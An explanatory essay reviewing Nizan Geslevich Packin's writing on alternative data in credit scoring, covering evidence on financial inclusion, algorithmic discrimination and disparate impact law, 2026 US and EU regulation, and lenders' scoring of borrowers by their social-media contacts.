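# Nizan Geslevich Packin on alternative data, algorithmic credit scoring and financial inclusion

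## Credit scores, thin files and the case for alternative data

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on data about past borrowers. Most American lenders consult one before deciding whether to lend and at what price. A person who has never borrowed usually has no score. Since the 2008 financial crisis, lenders and start-ups have tried to fill that gap with alternative data, meaning information that conventional credit reports omit, such as rent, utility bills, bank transactions, phone use and social media. Supporters say the practice can increase financial inclusion, which means giving people whom banks have left out access to useful and affordable financial services.

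Nizan Geslevich Packin, who teaches law at the University of Haifa after almost a decade at the City University of New York, has written about this practice since 2016, most often with Yafit Lev-Aretz. Their *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* (2016) set out the core of the argument, and they also published *Big Data and Social Netbanks* that year. They went on to write book chapters together in 2017, 2018 and 2020, and two more articles in 2024, *Crypto Native Credit Score* and *Decentralized Credit Scoring*. Packin wrote *Consumer Finance and AI* (2020) and *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* (2021) alone.

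### How a conventional score is made

To build a score, a firm takes the records of many past borrowers, marks which of them defaulted within a set period, and works out which entries in their earlier records went with default. The traditional technique is logistic regression, which fits a formula of this kind:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

In this formula, p is the chance of default, each x is a fact from the credit record, such as the number of late payments, and each b is the weight that best fits the data on past borrowers. The firm puts a new applicant's facts into the formula with the same weights and converts the result into points on a scale.

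FICO, which devised its formula in the 1950s, still sets the American standard for credit scores. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, gives the approximate weights in a typical FICO score: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10% and the mix of credit types 10%. All five describe borrowing, so someone who has paid rent on time for twenty years but never taken a loan has no data for any of them.

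Even people who have borrowed may lack a score. FICO's general models require an account more than six months old and some activity in the past six months, as Zhao and Cochran explain in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025). VantageScore, a rival that the three big credit bureaus developed together, has looser requirements, so whether a person counts as unscored depends partly on which model the lender uses. A person whose record has too little information for a conventional score has a thin file, and a person with no record at all is credit invisible. Both groups generally struggle to get car loans and mortgages, and without a loan they cannot build the credit record they need to qualify.

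Two federal statutes govern the process. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and lets people see their reports, dispute errors and add a note if a dispute is not resolved. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans credit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. It applies to everyone who takes part in the credit decision, including department stores as well as banks. ECOA also entitles rejected applicants to an adverse action notice, which states the reasons for the refusal. For decades regulators interpreted the act as also covering disparate impact, which is unequal harm from a rule that is neutral on its face. Neither statute requires anyone to produce a score for a person who lacks one.

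### Kinds of alternative data

Alternative data differ most usefully in how far they stand from the act of repaying a debt.

Of the types of alternative data, rent and utility bills are the most like loan repayments, because they fall due every month and missing one is much like missing an instalment. FICO announced in 2015 that it would use phone and utility bills, along with property and public records, for people it could not otherwise score.

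Bank transactions show more about a borrower's ability to pay than about their willingness. They show when wages arrive, how much money is left at the end of the month, and how many days the account was overdrawn.

Phone use is less direct evidence of creditworthiness. Lenders in developing countries study how often customers top up their airtime, how long their calls last and where they make them, on the theory that people with regular habits tend to repay regularly.

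Some lenders go further and infer credit risk from browsing and shopping habits. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz give several examples. One credit card issuer found that customers who bought felt pads for their furniture were excellent credit risks. Douglas Merrill, who founded the lender ZestFinance, said that people who type entirely in capitals, or entirely in lower case, are more likely to default, other things being equal. Card companies have treated charges for marriage counselling as a warning, and may respond with a lower credit line or a higher rate. Felt pads may predict repayment because careful people protect their floors, but the link between capitalization and default is harder to explain, and a correlation found this year may not hold next year.

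At the far end are social contacts, where lenders such as Lenddo judged an applicant partly by other people's behaviour.

One source can support both a short inference and a long one, which complicates the ordering. The same bank statement can show a salary and a payment to a marriage counsellor. Eshandi, a Zambian lender that Singhal and ElShazly studied, checks mobile-money records for school fees, which count in the customer's favour, and for betting, which counts against. The conclusion a lender draws therefore matters as well as the data's source. A rule that simply allows "bank data" would also allow inferences from marriage-counselling payments.

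Some lenders voluntarily limit the kinds of data they use. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Jason Gross of the card company Petal said it was prudent to start with financial information, because much of it was still unused, and that counting Facebook friends or phone contacts raised tricky problems in judging risk.

### The inclusion argument

The case for lending on alternative data runs through four premises.

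1. Many people without scores would repay a loan.
2. New data can pick them out.
3. Lenders who can pick them out will offer them credit.
4. That credit will leave them better off.

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz accept most of this. They criticize conventional scoring for failing to broaden inclusion, call big data a better and cheaper way to predict risk, and describe lenders earning impressive revenues from customers banks had neglected. Their one reservation about prediction concerns social data. In a footnote, they cite a University of Pennsylvania study that found its effect on accuracy ambiguous.

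They are more optimistic in the text than in the notes about whether borrowers benefit from credit. In the text, they describe access to credit as "a cornerstone of financial advancement" and say that the alternative for people without scores is a payday loan with excessive fees. In the notes, they cite a claim that permissive credit has driven up consumer bankruptcies around the world, and critics who say that microfinance, or small loans to poor people, failed to raise incomes or made poverty worse. They therefore give only qualified support to the fourth premise, on which the whole case for inclusion depends.

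### How many people have no score

In their 2016 article, Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz wrote that about 26 million American adults had no credit records and 19.4 million had records that a standard model could not score, together nearly a fifth of all adults. Both numbers came from a 2015 report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and described December 2010. They also repeated FICO's claim that alternative data would let it score about 15 million of the 53 million Americans whom its traditional formula could not.

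They also gave a larger figure of 67 million "underserved" people, whom they mislabelled as having thin or no credit files. The survey they cite, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, covers unbanked households, which have no bank account, and underbanked households, which have an account but also use services such as cheque cashers or payday lenders. Many people in these households have credit scores.

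The CFPB has since found that its numbers were wrong. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) roughly halved the estimated number of people with no credit record in 2010 and raised the number with an unscored record.

| Share of US adults | December 2010, as published in 2015 | December 2010, corrected | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% (25.9 million) | 5.8% (13.5 million) | 2.7% (7.0 million) |
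| Record but no score | 8.3% (19.4 million) | 12.7% (29.7 million) | 9.8% (about 25 million) |

On the corrected figures, the number of Americans with no credit record or too little recent information to be scored fell from about 43 million in 2010 to about 32 million in 2020. In 2020, 5.9% of adults had records with no recent activity, 3.9% had records with too little information, and only 2.7% had no record. Most unscored Americans have therefore dealt with lenders before. Kambara traces the error in the earlier figures to a data set that left out records containing only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. Some of the people who appeared to have no record in 2015 had left a debt unpaid, and lenders have good reason to distinguish them from people who merely stopped using credit.

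FICO's research from the same period also supports the premise that many unscored people would repay, though according to Knowledge at Wharton, FICO found in 2015 that people without scores default at three times the rate of people with them. Using alternative data, FICO could score about half of the unscored group, and more than a third of those scored 620 or above. That is roughly one unscored person in six, and 620 is still subprime by the article's cutoff of 680. Lenders therefore depend on prediction to find the minority who would repay among riskier applicants.

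### Can new data find them?

The usual measure of how well a model predicts default is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

The most favourable evidence comes from phone data. In *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring*, Alok, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used the private records of a large Indian fintech lender. They found that the number and types of apps on a borrower's phone, measures of social connection, and "deep social footprints" drawn from call logs could substitute for a credit bureau score in judging risk. They then used machine learning in a counterfactual analysis, which predicted that a lender relying on such data could lend to more people who lack scores without more defaults. The first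 result directly supports the premise about prediction. The second is a forecast of access and does not show how many people received loans. It also relies on data that Indian lenders may no longer collect, since the central bank's rules now bar them from accessing contact lists and call logs, as Singhal and ElShazly note.

American research has focused on bank-account records, or cash-flow data. An earlier analysis by the nonprofit FinRegLab used loan records from six firms that already relied on such data to lend. In its newer and much larger study, funded by JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, Zhao and Cochran matched credit bureau files to bank transactions for 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They counted a default if, within twelve months, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt or seized the collateral.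 They built models with and without cash-flow data, using logistic regression and machine learning, and tested them on about 108,000 people whose data they had held back. The approval rates below come from a simulation with a 3% risk cut-off, which a cautious mainstream lender might use.

| Model | AUC | Simulated approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau data, logistic regression | 0.8653 | 65.2% |
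| Bureau and cash-flow data, logistic regression | 0.8682 | 65.7% |
| Credit bureau data, machine learning | 0.8831 | 67.7% |
| Bureau and cash-flow data, machine learning | 0.8854 | 68.2% |
| Conventional credit score alone | 0.8662 | 65.2% |
| Score and cash-flow data, logistic regression | 0.8704 | 66.2% |
| Score and cash-flow data, machine learning | 0.8723 | 65.6% |

The new data helped, but not by much. Most of the improvement came from applying machine learning to the records that lenders already held.

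This is a weak test of the inclusion argument, though, because it leaves out the people the argument is about. Everyone in the sample had a bank account and a loan, and Zhao and Cochran dropped the 2,588 people without a credit score so that they could compare their models with a credit score. Applicants whom every lender had refused never entered the data. Zhao and Cochran believe that cash-flow data would do more for people with little or no credit history, but say they cannot be definite. Their guess is reasonable, because bank records mostly repeat what a lender already knows about people with full files, but may be the only information available about a credit invisible person.

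### From prediction to approval

The last two rows of the table show that better prediction does not always lead to more approvals. The machine-learning model ranks borrowers more accurately than the logistic one, yet a lender using it would approve fewer of them. Zhao and Cochran found a similar pattern at the looser cut-offs that subprime lenders use, where better models had smaller effects on approvals, or reduced them, while screening out more of the people who later defaulted.

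Suppose a lender knows only that 5% of its applicants default. If it accepts a default risk of at most 3%, it must refuse everyone, so new information can only add approvals. A lender that accepts a risk of up to 10% would approve everyone, and new information could only reduce approvals. Alternative data should therefore widen access where cautious lenders now reject all unscored applicants, and may narrow it among high-cost lenders who approve almost everyone.

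Singhal and ElShazly cite a survey of 125 American lending executives in which 90% thought alternative data would help them approve more qualified borrowers, but only 43% used any. They also map 448 firms that use such data to score borrowers or make loans, most of them founded in the past decade. About 78% of these firms advertise that they serve people with low incomes or thin files, though Singhal and ElShazly say this is hard to verify and may be partly a matter of reputation.

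Figures from individual firms are more informative, and they vary widely. At Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, about 65% of customers are first-time borrowers. Kaleidofin, an Indian firm whose scores have been used in more than 7.5 million loans, reports a share of 12%. Lenders can therefore make millions of loans using alternative data while still lending mainly to people who already had credit.

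### Are the borrowers better off?

The evidence is weakest here. Singhal and ElShazly state that they did not evaluate how well the models perform, and their two borrower data sets describe customers without comparing them to similar people who got no loan.

Eshandi approved about 850,000 microloans in Zambia in 2024, averaging around $20, and granted them automatically to anyone whose machine-learning score exceeded 0.9. A quarter of the women and 22% of the men received four or more. The authors take repeat borrowing as a sign of reliability and a step towards formal finance. They may be right, but the same score determines every approval, so repeat loans partly reflect that score. Someone who takes four $20 loans in a year could also belong to a household that keeps running out of money.

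The Vexi data are more relevant, because the company asked customers what the card had done for them. Among new customers with a family business, 42% of the women and 24% of the men said it had helped the business grow. Only 7% of the women and 6% of the men said it had helped them avoid high-interest loans. The loan figures are directly relevant to the 2016 article, where escape from payday lenders is a large part of the value of inclusion. The respondents had only recently received their cards, so the share may rise with time.

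A refusal can also leave an applicant better off. In Zhao and Cochran's simulations at the cautious cut-off, machine-learning models built on full credit bureau data approved at least 9% fewer of the people who later defaulted than comparable logistic models did. Some of those people would have avoided a debt they could not repay, a collection record and a worse score. A count of new approvals omits them and gives loans that end badly the same weight as loans that are repaid.

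## Opacity and discrimination in algorithmic lending

A model can rank borrowers accurately on average and still treat some of them unfairly if it relies on wrong records or on variables that stand in for race. A refused applicant may have no way of finding out. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz argue that conventional credit scores already have these defects and that big data and machine learning make them worse.

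Some of their evidence about conventional scores is weaker than they suggest. They cite a 2012 CFPB study of 200,000 credit files as a sign that scores are arbitrary. The study found that one consumer in five would buy a score meaningfully different from the one a lender would see. But it compared scores from different formulas, and two formulas can disagree about a person while both predict default fairly well. The study is better evidence that people cannot easily find out what score a lender will see.

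### The four faults

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz name four faults in algorithmic scoring: bad data, biased modelling, loss of human control and secrecy.

Online data contain errors and gaps, which grow worse when a lender merges several sources. They also cover some people better than others, since many people are not active on social media. Large data sets also produce meaningless correlations. A lender that tests 10,000 irrelevant variables at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 500 of them to look predictive. Testing on held-back data, as Zhao and Cochran did, catches most of these false correlations but not the effects of past prejudice. If loan officers once turned away good applicants from a neighbourhood, the lender has few records of repaid loans from there, and new applicants may look riskier than they are.

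The people who build a score add bias through their choices of which records to include, what counts as default and which facts to combine into a variable. For example, a lender that trains its model to predict profit instead of repayment may favour customers who regularly pay late fees.

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz describe a loss of human control, by which they mean that a model can infer forbidden traits such as race or sex even if nobody supplies them, because other facts in a rich data set encode them. They call this process "unsupervised machine learning", which is the wrong term for most credit scoring. Unsupervised methods find groupings in data with no recorded outcome. Default prediction is normally supervised, because the lender already knows which past borrowers defaulted. Later in the same article, they call the learning supervised.

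The worry about forbidden traits still applies after the correction, because a supervised model gives weight to anything that helps predict default, including a proxy for race. But the correction weakens their claim that such models are almost immune to scrutiny. Supervised training leaves a record of outcomes, which an examiner can use to compare how often the model wrongly flagged good borrowers in each group. This check is incomplete because refused applicants are again missing from the data.

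### Secrecy and complexity

Secrecy, as Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz describe it, covers both hidden code and hidden choices about which data to collect and which correlations to look for. Companies have a commercial motive for hiding both, because publishing a model gives it to competitors, and trade-secret law protects this secrecy. Some models are also technically hard to explain, even for the firms that own them.

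Secrecy and complexity often occur separately. A lender may keep a logistic formula with twenty weights secret, yet its staff can see exactly which entries lowered an applicant's score. Another lender could publish a model of thousands of decision trees, and few readers could say why it rejected a particular applicant. A court or regulator can order a lender to disclose its model, but explaining a complex model takes technical work, such as changing one entry in an application at a time and recording how the score changes. The result is an approximation, and when several variables carry the same information, different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

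### Proxies

A proxy is a variable that lenders are permitted to use but that can reveal a prohibited one, such as race. Postcodes are the standard example, because many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz point out that whether customers bank by phone or web browser can also signal race, because African-American and Latino customers were far more likely to use a mobile phone to access their accounts.

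They also report that researchers could predict traits from ethnicity to parental separation with 80 to 90% accuracy using only Facebook "likes". Accuracy varied more widely in the original study, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), from 60% for whether a user's parents had separated, where guessing would achieve 50%, to 95% for distinguishing Black users from white users. Race was the easiest trait to predict, so deleting it from a lender's data may do very little to prevent discrimination.

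A gap in average credit scores does not prove that proxies cause it. The Federal Reserve reported in 2007 that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower average scores than white and Asian Americans. In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012), Avery, Brevoort and Canner tested whether the variables in a credit history score predict default within each group or only distinguish one group from another. They found no evidence that the variables act as proxies for race or sex, but found that they do so to a limited extent for age. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz cite this study in a footnote, but only for the critics' argument that permitted variables act as proxies. The study's findings apply to conventional credit records. Phone habits and social contacts are less directly connected to repayment and could easily do worse on the same test.

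### How a disparate impact claim works

Disparate impact law starts from the effects of a practice, whatever the lender intended. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan. The lender's model uses postcodes and approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.70. The table compares this invented model with a second one that uses bank-account data instead of postcodes.

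| | Model with postcodes | Model with bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 600 | 560 |
| Approved from group B | 420 | 460 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Defaults among the 1,020 loans | 41 | 43 |

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the test that federal regulators long applied. A challenger had to show that a practice harmed a protected group disproportionately. Here the challenger would point to the ratio of 0.70 and try to trace it to the postcodes. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, though credit law has no fixed threshold.

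The lender could defend the model by showing that it met a legitimate business need, most obviously by proving that it predicted default among new applicants. The challenger could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another method that serves the same need about as well with less unequal results. Using the model with bank data, the lender would make the same number of loans and approve 40 more people from group B, but there would be two more defaults. The parties would argue over whether, with those extra defaults, the model still serves the lender's need about as well.

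The challenger may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### The limits of disclosure

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz consider two existing remedies, mandatory disclosure and disparate impact claims, and find both insufficient. They object to relying on disclosure alone, but call it "a key component" of financial regulation and say that lenders should reveal which online sources they consult and any findings that affected the decision.

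Disclosure may do little to help consumers, who have limited time and attention. Research on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and mutual funds found that long disclosure documents did not help people choose well. A written summary also cannot convey a sufficiently complex model, and its writers may not fully understand the model themselves. Consumer agencies may also lack the staff or expertise to use what firms reveal.

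The evidence on long documents concerns people choosing between products before they sign anything. A refused applicant, by contrast, needs two or three true reasons and has a strong motive to read them. An examiner with a statistician and a copy of the model is even better placed to use detailed information. The research is therefore a good argument against giving every borrower a technical manual, but it has little bearing on refusal notices or regulators' access to models.

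### Testing a secret model

They concede that disparate impact law could address the harms of social credit that resemble those of traditional scoring. But they object that scoring still has discriminatory effects despite years of evidence of them, and that it is unclear whether anyone can use the doctrine against an algorithm. To find a prohibited human bias, they write, a challenger would need the source code, the programmers' logs and algorithms that trade-secret law protects.

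This is more than the doctrine requires. By their own definition, disparate impact does not depend on intent, so a challenger can begin with approval rates without examining the programmers' motives. Access to the algorithm matters more when the challenger looks for a less discriminatory alternative, but litigation can sometimes provide it. Their footnotes describe a case against the insurer Allstate over credit scoring that affected about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. The settlement allowed the plaintiffs' experts to critique and refine future scoring models.

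Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An examiner can rerun a model with one fact about an applicant changed, compare approval rates at different cut-offs, or retrain the model without a suspect variable. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's judgment this way, and the officer may not know why an applicant seemed risky. The paper's argument depends on rules that require firms to keep their training data and record their design choices.

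Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz are right that outsiders often lack access to firms' models. The natural remedy is to require firms to keep records and let examiners test the models, which would make disparate impact claims more effective. In their 2018 chapter, *Learning Algorithms and Discrimination*, they still found it unclear how far disparate impact doctrine reached algorithmic bias. The chapter also extended their argument from finance to employment, health care, education and the legal system.

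### Second opinions

A lender may gain little from explaining its decisions and allowing appeals if people assume that the computer is right. To test whether people assume this, Geslevich Packin (2020), in *Consumer Finance and AI*, surveyed 800 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents imagined investing either 15% or 60% of their savings on the advice of either a "reputable stockbroker" or a "reputable online automated investment advisor". They rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that they had received the best possible recommendation.

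Respondents with the automated adviser were more confident at both levels of investment. Age, sex, race, class, education and politics did not explain the difference. Geslevich Packin then told the respondents that the investment had lost 30% and asked how likely they were to use the same service again. Those with the automated adviser said they were more likely to do so. The p-value was 0.0014, which means that if there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 700 surveys.

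The result may reflect people's views of stockbrokers, who often earn commission, as much as their views of algorithms. Geslevich Packin acknowledges that people who work on Mechanical Turk may trust technology more than most, and cites earlier experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The survey concerned investment advice and included no question about whether respondents would seek a second opinion, so it is weak evidence about how people respond when a lender refuses them a loan. People can also like automated advice and still distrust the company selling it. In a national survey by Consumer Reports (2026), fewer than one American in ten completely trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly.

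The article is more persuasive about human reviewers. European data protection law lets people ask for human review of some automated decisions, but Geslevich Packin expects reviewers to defer to the result they are supposed to check. Jurors have similar trouble ignoring evidence that a judge has told them to disregard. The article proposes outside audits of algorithms, with rewards for people who find faults. It also proposes personalized prompts to seek a second opinion, possibly from another algorithm. Another algorithm would help a rejected borrower only if it used different data or assumptions, because two lenders that rely on the same faulty record will probably make the same mistake.

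### Regulating results

Two later works propose regulating a system's results, which reduces the need to inspect its code. In *Disability Discrimination Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Social Scoring* (2021), Geslevich Packin argues that algorithms rank disabled people lower because they apply the same correlations to everyone. For example, a lender that treats unusual typing as a sign of risk might penalize someone who uses dictation software. The article calls for legislation requiring that disabled and able-bodied people in similar situations receive the same ranking, whether or not anyone meant to discriminate.

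The proposal addresses a gap in ECOA, whose list of protected groups omits disability. Its main difficulty is deciding who counts as similarly situated. If a disability has reduced someone's income, a lender could say that they resemble others on low incomes and give them all the same poor score. Enforcement would also require information about disabilities that many applicants would prefer to keep private.

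Geslevich Packin and Nippani, in *Ranking Season* (2022), examine the conduct of whole banks rather than individual decisions. Their main example is the distribution of federal relief money during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some banks put large customers first and discriminated against businesses owned by women and minorities. They propose rating banks on diversity, equity and inclusion, using a system modelled on CAMELS, the scale supervisors use to rate banks' financial soundness. CAMELS ratings are confidential, but in their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A Ranking Season Would Help Combat Discrimination by Commercial Banks* (2021), they say the new ratings should be public and easy to read. The government would favour better-rated banks when it next distributed funds.

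A public rating would give banks a reason to improve without anyone having to win a lawsuit. But it would do little for someone wrongly denied credit because of a model, and it would put no pressure on a fintech lender that never handles government money.

### American law in December 2026

Federal credit regulations no longer recognize disparate impact. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to remove the doctrine from their guidance, rules and enforcement. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements ECOA, to state that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The amendment took effect on 21 July.

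The revised regulation still forbids lenders from designing or applying proxies to intentionally favour or harm a protected group. It does not cover proxies that a model finds without anyone intending it, which are the kind that most concerns Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz. In the invented example, applicants from group B would have to prove that the lender used postcodes to disadvantage them. Lenders also have less reason to look for a fairer model, because an unintended gap no longer breaches the regulation.

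Courts may still disagree with the CFPB, since Congress has not changed ECOA itself. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October. The challengers can point to committee reports from the 1970s in which Congress endorsed the effects test. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports effects-test claims.

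The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so borrowers can still bring them over home loans. For credit cards and personal loans, which many alternative-data lenders offer, borrowers must rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

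The rules on adverse action notices remain in force after the 2026 amendments. A lender that refuses credit must give specific, accurate reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

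The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars, both of which it withdrew in May 2025. The 2022 circular said that a lender could not excuse a deficient notice by claiming that its technology was too complicated to understand. The 2023 circular said that a phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if particular purchases had led to the decision. NCLC (2025) points out that the withdrawals did not change the underlying statutes and regulations, so lenders must still give reasons even if their models are complex. But if a lender marks someone down for paying a marriage counsellor, that person now has less official support for demanding that the notice say so.

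### The EU AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, places duties on firms before anyone complains. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

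Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act also addresses Geslevich Packin's concern about human reviewers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the results and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

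## Judging borrowers by their contacts, and the right to be unnetworked

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz use the term "social credit" for private lenders' scoring of people by their social media activity and contacts. It is unrelated to the Chinese government programme of that name. Lenders who use it assume that people resemble their friends, so someone whose friends repay their debts will probably do the same. Social credit shares the faults of other algorithmic scoring and also uses data about people who never asked for a loan.

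### Lenddo and the Facebook patent

The best-known social lender was Lenddo, a start-up based in Hong Kong. Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) report in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* that applicants let Lenddo scan their online accounts, which could include Facebook, Gmail, Twitter and LinkedIn. Lenddo then calculated a score that decided whether they got a loan and on what terms. At one stage it searched messages for shared slang, which suggested that two people were close. When a borrower defaulted, Lenddo could lower the scores of the borrower's friends. By early 2015 it had stopped lending and was selling its scoring to other businesses, including banks and phone companies.

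Facebook obtained a patent on a cruder method in August 2015. The lender averages the credit ratings of an applicant's contacts and rejects the application if the average falls below a minimum. If the minimum is 650 and the applicant's three contacts score 700, 640 and 580, the average is 640 and the lender rejects the application. Dropping the contact who scores 580 would raise the average to 670, and adding a fourth who scores 680 would raise it to 650. Either step would let the application proceed without changing the applicant's ability to repay. The patent does not show that Facebook ever used the method.

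### The contacts' privacy

Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz have little objection when applicants knowingly let a lender look at their social media accounts in the hope of a better rate. They compare this to Snapshot, a scheme in which more than 2.5 million drivers let the insurer Progressive record how they drive in the hope of cheaper insurance. They defend such exchanges on grounds of freedom of contract.

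An applicant's contacts have not agreed to let the lender use their information, and the authors call the resulting harm derivative privacy harm. The harm is greatest when an applicant hands over a password, because the lender can then see posts and photographs that contacts shared only with friends. A lender that looks only at public pages intrudes less, but it may infer things that a contact never disclosed. It may also keep the information until the contact applies for a loan. The authors assume that lenders keep it, but admit that descriptions of lenders' practices leave this unclear.

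To explain why using public information can still be wrong, they use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to the theory, each social setting has norms about what people may disclose there and where the information may go next, and breaching either kind of norm invades privacy. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Similarly, someone who posts about losing a job is talking to friends, and a lender breaches both kinds of norm if it uses the post to mark down a friend who has applied for a loan. The applicant has no such complaint, because they chose to send the information to the lender.

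The authors concede that this argument would weaken if social credit became common, because people would come to expect it and an objection based on unexpected use would be "unpersuasive at best". This is a serious concession, because it implies that lenders could make the practice acceptable by using it widely enough. Consent is a firmer basis for the objection, since people can expect lenders to read their posts without having agreed to it. The authors could also have made more use of Nissenbaum's theory. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum judges new practices partly by whether they serve the purposes of the setting they disrupt. A practice that makes people weigh up their friends' finances could damage friendship however familiar it became.

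### Unraveling

An applicant's consent may also be less free than it looks. Voluntary disclosure becomes practically compulsory when others read silence as a bad sign, a process called unraveling.

Suppose five borrowers have default risks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, and a lender that cannot tell them apart treats each as a 6% risk. The lender then offers to assess anyone who gives it access to a social media account, and its assessments are accurate. The borrowers at 2% and 4% accept because they will get better rates. The other three have an average risk of 8%, so the borrower at 6% now gains by accepting too. The remaining two average 9%, so the borrower at 8% also accepts. Only the borrower at 10% has not accepted, and the lender can infer that borrower's high risk from the refusal.

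In Wei and colleagues' formula, a lender breaks even at an interest rate of p / (1 − p), where p is the default risk, if it loses the whole loan in a default and could earn nothing by investing the money elsewhere. The riskiest borrower's rate therefore rises from 6.4% to 11.1%, although that borrower has disclosed nothing and is no more likely to default than before.

Unraveling can stop early if some good borrowers refuse to disclose on principle. Suppose the borrower at 2% values privacy too highly to disclose. The borrowers at 4% and 6% still leave the group, but the remaining three, at 2, 8 and 10%, now average 6.7%, so the borrower at 8% is better off staying. The borrower at 2% protects the other two from exposure and pays more than three times the rate that a 2% risk would justify.

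Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz call such people Type A and expect most of them to be wealthy enough to afford the extra cost. Type B consumers drop some of their contacts to raise their scores. Type C consumers do nothing, because they are lazy or do not understand the system. Type D consumers have weak finances and stay off social networks to hide them, without realizing that lenders will treat their absence as a warning.

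The authors are too quick to class the last two types as irrational. In the example, the borrower at 10% gets the same rate with or without disclosing. The authors also see no rational explanation for keeping contacts who lower one's score, yet they later argue that a varied circle of friends may be worth more than a cheaper loan.

### The predicted segregation

They expect the pruning to have the widest effects. People would drop contacts who had gone bankrupt, lost their jobs or lived in poor neighbourhoods. Because online contact helps keep offline friendships alive, many of these people would lose touch altogether. Poorer people would then have fewer acquaintances to tell them about opportunities or introduce them to others, and would find it harder to move up. Someone who had escaped poverty would have a financial reason to cut off childhood friends. The authors describe this as the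 right to be forgotten turning into a duty.

Their evidence that people would react this way comes from university admissions and hiring. In one survey, 26.4% of students said they had removed their names from photographs or planned to, and 12.1% said they had deleted accounts or planned to. In another, 40% of job seekers had changed their social media presence. These surveys show that people tidy their profiles when they think someone important is looking. But removing your name from a photograph is a much smaller sacrifice than dropping a friend, and none of the figures concerns friendships or credit.

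The authors also write that Wei and colleagues "found" that social credit would probably make people's online friends more economically similar to them. That study is a mathematical model with no data on borrowers' behavior, so the segregation claim is a prediction in both works.

In the model, people differ in creditworthiness, meet at random and prefer friends who are like themselves. The lender has an imperfect signal about each person, such as a financial record, and combines the applicant's signal with those of the applicant's friends. If the applicant has n friends, the applicant's own signal receives a weight of

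1 / (1 + n / (c + 1))

and the friends share the rest equally. Here c measures how precise the signals are. When c is 1, a person's own record is as informative as knowing a friend's true creditworthiness. An applicant with three friends would then receive a score based 40% on their own record and 20% on each friend's. If c were 9, the applicant's own record would count for 77%. A lender would therefore rely most on friends where financial records are poor, which is also where it has most reason to try social credit.

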